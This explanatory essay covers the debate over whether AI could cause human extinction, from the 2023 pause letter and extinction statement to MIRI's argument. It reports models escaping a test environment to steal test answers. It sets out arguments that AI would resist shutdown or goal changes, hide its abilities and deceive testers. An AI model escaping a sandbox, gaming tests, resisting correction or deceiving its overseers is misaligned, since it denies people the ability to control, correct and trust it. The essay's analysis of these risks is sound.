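# The argument that AI could cause human extinction, and the dispute over whether saying so is hype

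## What the 2023 open letter said, and where "everyone dies" comes from

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction is roughly that companies are trying to build machines more capable than people, nobody knows how to keep such machines under control, and the result could be the death of every human being. Some AI researchers think this is the likely outcome if the companies succeed. Others consider the danger real but uncertain, or find it implausible, and some critics regard the warning itself as hype that makes the companies' products look impressive.

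Philosophers and computer scientists had discussed for decades the idea that AI could cause human extinction. It reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023 through three short texts. An open letter in March asked for a pause in AI development, a magazine article published the same day criticized the letter as too mild, and a one-sentence statement followed in May. People often confuse the three, but only the article predicts extinction. The May statement calls it a risk, and the open letter doesn't mention it.

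### The pause letter and its argument

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, and published on March 29, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to write and answer questions by processing enormous amounts of text. Training is the long, expensive computation that gives a model its abilities before anyone uses it, so the request applied only to future models.

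Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the release, and the institute had 27,565 by May 5. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, headed the list. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. So did Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about large language models, which suggests that a person could sign without believing that superhuman machines were imminent. The prominent names include three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) whose work the pause would have interrupted.

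The letter mixes complaint, rhetorical question and demand. Put in order, its argument is this:

1. AI systems that rival human intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity.
2. Current systems are beginning to rival people at general tasks, and the labs are racing to build stronger ones.
3. Nobody, the builders included, can understand, predict or reliably control these systems.
4. Developers should build powerful AI only when they have good grounds for confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the better the grounds must be.
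5. Nobody has such grounds now, because the necessary planning and management are not happening.
6. A public and verifiable pause, binding on all the key developers, would give the labs and independent experts time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts to audit them.
7. Therefore the labs should pause now, and if they cannot arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

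The letter stated that planning was lacking but only implied that justified confidence was lacking too. It also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used to build new models. The institute agreed and said that point had come.

The letter's argument rests mainly on the rule that powerful AI should not be built until there is confidence that it is safe. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as drug regulation does. It needs no forecast of disaster, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can accept it. Someone who rejects the letter's conclusion has to argue either that so strict a rule did not apply to language models or that a pause would not have produced the required confidence. To head off the objection that nobody stops a technology on such grounds,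 the letter lists cases where society had held back: human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics.

The letter's argument is weakest in connecting that rule to the figure of six months. It says the new safety rules should ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it doesn't show that six months would be enough to meet this standard, or explain what should happen if it weren't.

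### What the institute did and did not ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered objections two days after the letter's release. It explained that the institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused charities, and that the other signatories saw it only when they were invited to sign. Not all of those signatories agreed with every line. Some of the signatures were fake, because the letter leaked onto social media before its release date and pranksters or malicious users added false names, which the institute then had to remove.

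The staff described a narrower demand than much of the coverage did. They did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale, and the pause would have bound a very small number of developers. They replied to the objection that "more powerful than GPT-4" has no clear meaning by saying that the total computation in a training run is a fair proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. They thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They also suspected that the labs would like a pause but kept going for fear of their competitors, in which case a joint promise to pause would relieve the pressure on each lab.

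Their precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) because of possible hazards. At Asilomar they ruled out certain experiments, agreed on safety rules for the rest, and went back to work. This shows that researchers can stop and restart a promising line of work. It is weaker evidence that companies in a commercial race can do the same, and the institute had described the labs as being in a race.

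The staff also conceded that the governance measures on their list, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped the pause would build political will for that longer work. The letter makes more sense as a call for a first step than as a complete safety plan.

### Loss of control and replacement, but not extinction

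The letter does not predict that AI will kill everyone. The word "extinction" appears neither in it nor in the institute's answers two days later. The letter comes closest in two rhetorical questions, which ask whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also asks about propaganda and the automation of jobs, which have nothing to do with survival.

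In this debate, loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems they built. It is not the same as extinction. People might lose control of a system for a week, suffer great harm, and then regain it. They might also lose it permanently and live on under machines that make all the important decisions. Writers on the subject use the term "existential catastrophe" for permanent outcomes, including both extinction and a lasting loss of humanity's prospects in which people survive. The letter's phrase "replace us" could describe either of these, or a world in which human work and judgment no longer count for much. The letter does not specify which, and this vagueness probably helped it attract signatures from people with quite different worries.

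The notes are more explicit. The drafters cited twelve works for the claim that AI poses profound risks, and three of those have existential risk or "x-risk" in their titles. One of the three is a long study by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The list also includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which is about the present harms of large language models. A reader who followed the notes would have quickly found the extinction argument alongside an entirely different case for caution, and the letter's own argument doesn't depend on either one in particular.

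The open letter listed eight qualities that future AI systems should have, including accuracy, transparency, robustness and being "aligned". Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or users intend. The reply published the same day treated whether anyone could achieve alignment in time as nearly the whole question.

### "Everyone will die"

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed the letter. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on alignment, and had by then spent about twenty years trying to get the AI industry to take the danger seriously. He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none and said he respected those who had signed. But he thought the letter understated how serious the situation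 was and asked for too little to solve it.

Yudkowsky disagreed with the institute partly about where the danger begins. The institute had written about AI that competes with humans, but he thought the key issue was what happens after AI passes the human level. AI that substantially surpasses the best humans at essentially every mental task is usually called superintelligence. It took more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to its abilities in 2023, and Yudkowsky argued that making a superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone. He also argued that people could not learn by trial and error, as they have with other dangerous technologies, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. He concluded that "if we go ahead on this everyone will die".

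The phrase "everyone dies" entered the public argument here, and Yudkowsky meant it as an unqualified forecast. He and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, later expanded it into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Some steps in the argument are stronger than others. If a mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody would get a second attempt, unlike in aviation or nuclear power, where engineers learned a great deal from accidents. But showing that a mistake would kill everyone requires a separate account of what goals such a machine would have and what it would be able to do. The thirty years are a guess by analogy with how long the field took to build capable systems, and either problem might well be harder than the other.

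Yudkowsky's demands followed from his confidence. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (the chips used to train AI), track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as methods improve. He also wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war if that reduced the risk of large training runs. Many readers found this last part shocking, including some who shared his fears. Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce an international agreement and did not propose any particular attack, though he wanted enforcement to reach countries outside the agreement too. The proposal is grim but consistent if the alternative is near-certain death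 for everyone. If the chance of extinction is ten per cent, risking nuclear war to prevent it is much harder to justify, so the policy depends heavily on an estimate that most people who worry about AI do not share.

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did sign the pause letter that his colleague refused to sign, so the signers and those who refused were not two hostile camps.

### One sentence in May

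The March letter does not contain the word "extinction", which is central to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the release on May 30 to announce the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested the one-sentence format because a short text could win wider agreement than a long letter.

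This time the chief executives signed the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig. TIME reported that no Meta employee had signed.

The sentence commits its signatories to very little. It includes no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, and no call for a pause or any other measure. People who put the chance of extinction at one per cent and at ninety per cent could both sign it in good conscience. It also compares AI with nuclear war only loosely. The center headed its press release with the claim that the extinction risk from AI is "on Scale with Nuclear War", and newspapers mostly followed that headline, but the signatories had agreed only that both deserve to be priorities.

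In their preamble, reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, rejected the suggestion that this meant neglecting present harms. He wrote that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation were all important, and that societies can manage several risks at once. The statement shows that by May 2023 many leading researchers, and the heads of three frontier labs, were willing to put their names to extinction as a possibility worth acting on, but it doesn't show how likely any of them thought it was.

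### What became of the demand

No pause followed in 2023. Altman said in April that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025. A year after the letter, the institute observed that the labs had spent vast sums on infrastructure for ever larger systems.

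On October 22, 2025, the institute published its next large appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose supporters ranged from Hinton to the broadcaster Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Where the 2023 letter set a six-month limit and a threshold based on one existing model, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. This fixes a weakness in the 2023 letter, since the prohibition would end when there are grounds for confidence rather than on a set date. Human extinction is now mentioned by name, but only in the paragraph of context above the demand, at the end of a list that begins with economic obsolescence. By July 2026 the statement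 had 71,390 signatures.

The definition of superintelligence still varied. In the statement's context paragraph, superintelligence outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that the institute's website now dates five months after the launch, uses "most" instead, which would make the prohibition apply much earlier. Russell, who signed again, said in the press release that this was not a ban in the usual sense, but only a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the statement counterproductive and objected that any concrete version of such a policy "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For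 Now* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, did sign an appeal from inside the AI companies, "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools the world would need to slow AI development if it had to, but they did not ask for a slowdown at the time. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. They warned that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

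The timing was partly due to an accident OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and he said on a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". He had not signed the 2023 letter that asked for such a slowdown.

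"Pacing the Frontier" mentions control, as the March letter did, and again leaves out extinction. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gave the omission as one reason so many people could sign. Soares, quoted in the same newsletter, called it soft-pedalling. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the 1,224 signatories also disagree in their published comments. One OpenAI researcher wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague who also signed wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. According to a count that thezvi passed on, the signatories make up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per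 cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, with senior people well represented.

### Two questions that the debate merges

Since 2023, people have argued over two questions about these texts, often at the same time. One is whether AI could kill everyone, and how likely that is. The other is whether people who make this claim do so for honest reasons or because it brings them money, attention or favourable laws.

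People easily confuse whether a warning is true with what the person giving it stands to gain. In the institute's FAQ, the staff responded to the question of whether the letter "just fuel[s] AI hype" by saying that current systems are already impressive and that no law of nature rules out machines which match the best humans at almost any task. They added that they might be wrong. Their answer addresses whether the claims are true, but not what the institute stood to gain. The opposite confusion is as common. A critic notes that Altman signed the extinction statement while he ran a company that sells AI, and concludes that there is no danger. But a risk can be real even if someone exaggerates it to sell a product, and people with nothing to sell can also be sincerely mistaken.

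People's motives help us judge whether their claim is true only when we take it on trust. The Statement on AI Risk lists signatories but gives no argument, so its credibility depends on whether they understand the subject and believe what they signed. Yudkowsky's article gives reasons, which readers can test without knowing anything about him.

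## The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky gave his reasons only briefly in his 2023 article. The full argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Soares published in September 2025. MIRI's staff assembled an online supplement that addresses readers' questions chapter by chapter, including the accusation of fear-mongering. MIRI had also published a separate essay, *The Problem*, on its website by February 2025. Its writers worked independently of the book but made nearly the same argument.

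The argument goes as follows. AI will not stop improving when it reaches the human level. A machine that is very good at long, difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently, and present training methods cannot control which goals those are. Almost any goal will give it reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. People would lose a contest with something far more capable than they are. The builders would have to get it right the first time, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

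### No ceiling at the human level

Proponents argue that AI need not stop at human ability, because that ability reflects limits that engineers don't share. A larger brain needs a wider birth canal, and the canal can only widen so far before it interferes with walking upright. An engineer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. Evolution also did not shape brains for science, and even brilliant scientists are poor at mental arithmetic.

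A transistor can also switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. This compares parts rather than whole minds, and MIRI acknowledges that brains use far less energy, but language models already write prose and code much faster than any person. MIRI sees no reason why that advantage should disappear once a machine can also do the hardest thinking. A trained model is a file, so its owners can run as many copies as they have chips for, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and educate.

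Their main historical evidence is what happened when computers took up other tasks. In the board game Go, AI had never won a match against even the weakest professionals. Within about a year, it never lost one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It started with no knowledge of Go strategy and was stronger than any human three days later. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate unlimited practice for itself, which isn't possible in much of science. The example is good evidence that AI progress need not stop at the human level, but weaker evidence that AI will pass that level equally fast in every field.

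AI might learn to do AI research, which would make recursive self-improvement possible. Each system would be better than the last at designing its successor, so improvements could come faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. MIRI's writers think software is well suited to this process because programmers, or the program itself, can redesign it far more quickly and deeply than anyone can redesign a brain.

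Whether the loop would explode depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If each new idea takes so much more work to find that even the improved machines can't keep up, progress slows. The argument for extinction depends on machines ending up far more capable than people, whether or not the loop explodes. Speed matters mainly because a fast loop would leave people little time to study systems roughly as capable as themselves and find out what goes wrong with them.

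### Why a capable machine would pursue goals

MIRI's writers say an AI has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term result, whether or not it feels or desires anything. Their example is Stockfish, the strongest chess program. Nothing an opponent does will make it stop playing to win, but it is very flexible about how it wins. If an opponent blocks one plan, it immediately finds another.

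MIRI claims that any machine able to carry out long projects in the real world must resemble Stockfish in this respect, because real projects keep going wrong. Whoever runs a large engineering project has to notice each setback, find a way round it and return to the original aim, over many months. MIRI treats this ability as essentially the same thing as goal-directed behavior. People used to remark that ChatGPT didn't seem to want anything, and also that it was bad at large engineering projects or writing a long series of novels. MIRI thinks the two observations were connected. It cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned more than its predecessors and also persisted more at its tasks. Companies have a commercial reason to continue in this direction, since customers who give an AI a month's work want it to keep working when it runs into problems.

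The persistence that makes an AI useful when its goal is good also makes it dangerous when its goal isn't. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. To that AI, a person in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be.

Stockfish is relentless on the chessboard, but it does nothing to stop its user from closing the laptop, because the laptop isn't part of the game. The danger arises only if a machine makes plans about the real world, including its operators and its off switch. The authors expect this of any AI that can do the work of a scientist or run a company, because that work takes place in the real world. A critic could accept that capable AI will be persistent within each task and still doubt that it will pursue the same aims across all its tasks for years.

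### Why the goals would be wrong

The argument depends heavily on the claim that developers cannot choose what a superintelligence will pursue. If they could, its persistence and power would benefit humanity.

The argument starts from how developers make modern AI. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Nobody writes them by hand. An automatic procedure called gradient descent gives the model an example, measures the error in its answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model is good at the task. MIRI's writers say that developers grow such systems rather than design them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares a model's weights to DNA. Someone who reads a person's DNA letter by letter cannot tell how that person will behave, and engineers know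 even less about how weights produce a model's behavior.

The training procedure scores what the model does and has no access to its goals. One system might try to help its users, while another might try to get high ratings from them. As long as users can tell good help from bad, both systems behave alike and score well, so training doesn't favor the helpful one. Their behavior differs once the second finds a way to get high ratings without helping. Real goals could be more complicated than getting high ratings, and the authors expect a mix of strange preferences that happened to go along with good scores.

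Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for making chatbots agreeable, rewards a model for answers that human raters like, and one well-known result is flattery. MIRI expects the method to fail completely once a machine proposes plans that no rater is clever enough to judge. In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence and announced a team to solve the problem, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

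The best-known support for the claim is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection, like training, keeps whatever works by a single standard, in this case roughly how many copies of an individual's genes reach later generations. It produced human minds, but hardly anyone tries to maximise copies of their genes. People want many things that used to go together with having descendants, such as sweet and fatty food, and sex. When food was scarce, a taste for sugar helped people survive by leading them to ripe fruit. They later invented junk food and sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the craving without providing the energy it evolved to find. Contraception similarly lets people have sex without having children.

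| | Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the mind | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Standard of success | Copies of genes in later generations | Score on the training tasks |
| What the mind ends up seeking | Sweet food, sex and much else | Unknown; probably things that went along with a high score |
| What breaks the link | Inventions such as sucralose and contraception | New options that come with superhuman ability |

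The link broke only when people became clever enough to change their surroundings. By this analogy, an AI could behave exactly as its makers wish throughout training and stop once it has new options. Proponents of the argument also think an AI's eventual goals can't be predicted, just as nobody watching natural selection would have predicted that people would love ice cream or slapstick comedy.

The analogy shows that a process can select hard for one simple thing and produce a mind that pursues others, but it is a single case. Engineers also choose the training examples, test the results and can start again, and evolution has no equivalent. MIRI grants that deep learning (the kind of training behind modern AI) is much less random than natural selection. Its writers think the two are still alike in the way that matters, because both find the simplest solution that works and build on it little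 by little. The book's critics dispute how far the resemblance goes.

Researchers divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful machine to pursue. Stories about badly worded wishes illustrate this difficulty. Inner alignment is getting the chosen goal into the machine. MIRI's writers regard inner alignment as more fundamental, and think developers are so far from solving it that they could not give a machine even a badly chosen goal.

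Chatbots that are helpful nearly all the time look like evidence against this. Soares answered that objection on the podcast Clearer Thinking with the evolution analogy. MIRI's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement, adds that acting nicely 95 per cent of the time does not make an AI 95 per cent nice. Good conduct can have many causes, and most of them give no assurance about what the AI would do with far more power. *The Problem* compares a well-behaved AI to a trained tiger, whose trainer has taught it to connect certain acts with certain consequences but has not made it care whether he lives.

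### Why almost any goal puts people in the way

MIRI's *Instrumental Convergence* argues that some of an AI's behavior may be predictable even if its final goals are not. Some things are worth having because they help with almost any final goal, and the paper calls pursuing them an instrumental goal. It compares them to fuel, which almost all drivers have to stop for, wherever they are going.

Staying switched on is the simplest example. A machine cannot move its ball up the hill if someone shuts it down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would leave the ball where it is. Proponents of the argument therefore do not expect developers to correct a superintelligence's goals once it is powerful enough to resist.

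More energy, computing power, raw material and intelligence would help with most aims. An AI would also benefit from having no rivals. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might compete for the same resources or destroy the first. MIRI suggests that this could lead an AI to act early, since it doesn't control when its makers will finish the next model. The authors don't think a balance of power among several superintelligences would protect people, because once the machines had agreed on how to divide the resources, they would share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

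According to this argument, a superintelligence would not need to hate people to kill them, because it would be as indifferent to them as builders clearing a site are to the crabgrass growing there.

How much an AI would take depends on whether its goals have a limit. An AI with one small, limited goal would have little use for a whole planet, but one that wanted as much of something as possible could always use more. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with thousands or millions of odd preferences, and just one open-ended preference would make more resources useful to it. They add that an AI would favor plans that are more likely to succeed, which gives it some reason to seek control even when its goals are modest. They say "almost" any goal because an AI that cared about people would be an exception.

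### From losing control to everyone dying

The argument so far leads only to loss of control, which people might survive. MIRI offers three reasons for the further claim that everyone would die.

- **Resources.** People depend on air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could use all of these for something else, along with the matter in human bodies.
- **Competition.** People could threaten a superintelligence by building another one. If it had an easy way to remove that possibility for good, it would probably take it.
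- **Side effects.** Even an AI too powerful to fear people might build machinery that copies itself, spreading faster and faster. The waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

The last of these assumes vast industrial expansion, but it doesn't require AIs to decide to kill anyone. Soares made the same point on Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

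Some optimists reply with David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one gains most by concentrating on what it is most superior at and buying the rest. They argue that a superintelligence would therefore still find it worthwhile to trade with people. MIRI answers that the law does not hold when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. After cars arrived, people stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue. *But why would the AI kill us?* concedes that horses still exist, but mainly because some people are fond of them, and nobody yet knows how to make an AI fond of people.

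According to this argument, it is an illusion to hope that we would be safe if an AI cared about us a little. A tiny share of the universe would be plenty for humanity, so a weak preference for free people getting what they want might seem to be enough, but there are two problems. First, an AI's preferences would affect one another. Humans who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit us into something it liked better. Second, "free people getting what they want" has many possible meanings, most of them bad. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might impose the moral outlook of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them.

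Several of their examples leave some form of humanity alive. Keeping altered humans as an exhibit would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. The authors present these cases as illustrations and expect that events would never get even that far. But the claim that literally everyone dies requires an AI with no concern for people, or none that involves keeping any of them alive, which is a stronger assumption than that its concern would be distorted. Someone who doubts this assumption could accept the rest of the argument and predict permanent rule by machines instead.

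### Why people would lose

The authors think nobody can say exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. An amateur who plays against the chess program Stockfish can predict that he will lose, but he can't predict its moves, because then he would play as well as it does. MIRI quotes a similar comparison by Stuart Russell, who described the world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

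To illustrate the difference in ability, the institute's writers describe a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. A modern army would easily defeat one from the eleventh century because of what people invented in between, and at that speed those thousand years would take them a little over five weeks.

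They admit that thinking is only part of invention. Someone also has to build things and run experiments, and a car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't get the shopping done a hundred times sooner. They answer that a very fast thinker would find ways to need fewer tests. Designers of space probes already do this, planning carefully and running cheap simulations because each real trial is expensive. They also expect a superintelligence to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments. This makes a large technological lead plausible, but the figure of two hundred years a week measures thought, and nobody knows how much technology that thought would yield.

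MIRI expects such an AI to hide its abilities, or make itself indispensable, until it could act decisively. The AI could prepare several plans at once and would need only one of them to work.

The chess comparison leaves out an important advantage that people would have at the start. Chess players begin with equal forces, but a new superintelligence would begin on computers that people own and power, and people would also have armies, factories and billions of hands. The authors reply that superior intelligence should count for more in the real world because it allows many more kinds of move than chess. People are also likely to give AI a growing role in the economy, which would reduce their initial advantage and make it costly to switch the machines off.

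### Why there is only one try

Developers get today's AI to behave by trying many approaches until one works. If they could do the same with superintelligence, they could fix it when it had the wrong goals. Yudkowsky had already said in 2023 that they could not, and the argument depends on this claim as much as on any other.

MIRI calls the decisive attempt the "first critical try". A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) defined a critical try as one that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. Launching a superintelligence would be critical in this sense because the system could stop its makers from launching a corrected version, for instance by killing them. Yudkowsky's historical parallels include spacecraft that nobody could go out and repair. An error cut off the only channel to the Viking lander on Mars, so its operators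 had no way to undo the mistake.

Testing an AI beforehand would be of limited help, because a friendly AI and a hostile one waiting for its chance to take over would behave alike until the chance came. Giving someone power in a board game while he knows you are watching doesn't show whether he would abuse great power. Likewise, testing an AI that has no chance of taking over doesn't show what it would do if it had one. Training away every visible sign of bad intent may only teach the AI to hide the signs. MIRI says researchers have already caught models clumsily deceiving their testers, and it worries that people dismiss the behavior because it is clumsy.

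Several researchers think Yudkowsky overemphasizes the single try. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has complained that he often slides from saying that people must succeed at the first critical try to saying that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments. Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that people still get to learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this. He wrote in 2022 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and for him the question is whether they can learn enough. That depends on how well the lessons carry over from machines that cannot kill us to machines that can. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that they might carry over, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the two situations may not differ in ways that matter.

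According to this argument, the obvious ways around the problem are inadequate. Developers could bury a superintelligence underground with no connection to anything, but that would defeat their purpose of building something useful. They could try to deceive it about its situation, but a mind good at spotting contradictions would probably see through the deception. They could ask other AIs to solve alignment, but then they would have to trust unaligned systems with extremely difficult research.

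### The conclusion depends on present methods

MIRI predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This claim is narrower than the book's title, which suggests that superintelligence would be fatal however anyone built it. In MIRI's view, it does not matter whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds it, because any of them would be growing a system whose goals they could neither set nor check.

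The condition comes from the claims about training and the single try. Growing AI by gradient descent leaves its goals to chance, and because no theory links how an AI behaves in training to how it behaves afterwards, builders would have to find out by experiment. If researchers could give a machine a chosen goal and verify that it has that goal, the argument would lose its main support, even though every claim about the machine's power would remain true.

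MIRI considers this possible in principle. Its supplement explains that nobody would have to list every human value and give it the right weight, because a superintelligence could instead aim to do what people mean and let them correct it when they notice a mistake. MIRI considers even this far beyond present techniques, especially for companies in a race, and expects that the research could take several generations. Its *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* says that its writers would love whatever strange minds humanity might one day build, but object to building them in a hurry.

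Their pessimism is partly about people and institutions. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". MIRI's writers doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few experts can tell a sound solution from a fatal one and many people have reasons to oversell their own proposals. A reader could agree with all the technical claims and still be more hopeful about institutions.

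It also explains why MIRI, like Yudkowsky in 2023, wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. MIRI asks them first to build an international "off switch" by confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites and agreeing in advance how to shut it down. The halt would last until researchers know how to align a superintelligence.

### What the authors claim to predict

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but not how. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* describes their analogy of an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can trace the path of each molecule, but anyone can see that the ice will melt. The middle part of their book tells a detailed story of an AI that takes over, but they offer it only as an example, as both Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explain. Showing that one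 step in the story is impossible would not refute them, since they expect a superintelligence to find some other way.

MIRI's *The Problem* gives no date for the arrival of AI more capable than any human. It does not rule out a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away. The argument would be the same if it took fifty years, provided the methods stayed the same.

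They are much more confident about the outcome. Without an aggressive policy response soon, MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%". The figure is a judgment rather than the result of a calculation, and it is high for an argument with this many parts. If the six main claims were independent and each was 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them were true would be about 53 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each claim would have to be more than 98 per cent likely.

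The claims are not really independent, which makes the high figure easier to defend. For example, a machine capable enough to defeat humanity is probably also capable of pursuing a goal for a long time. MIRI's writers also reject the idea that uncertainty about the details should pull the estimate towards even odds. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but the chance of winning is not one in two. They think nearly all the goals a superintelligence might end up with are losing tickets for humanity, so their confidence depends above all on the claim that developers cannot choose which goal it gets.

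## The view that the danger is serious but far from certain

Several of the best-known people who warn about AI accept most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and still expect humanity to survive. They think the chance of extinction is large enough to require action, but that nobody knows enough to call it certain.

### What Hinton, Bengio and Christiano say

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In December 2024 he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). He later said that 10 per cent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. In news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he places himself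 between deniers who put the chance at zero and prophets of doom who put it at 99 per cent. He also takes his figure to mean that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing.

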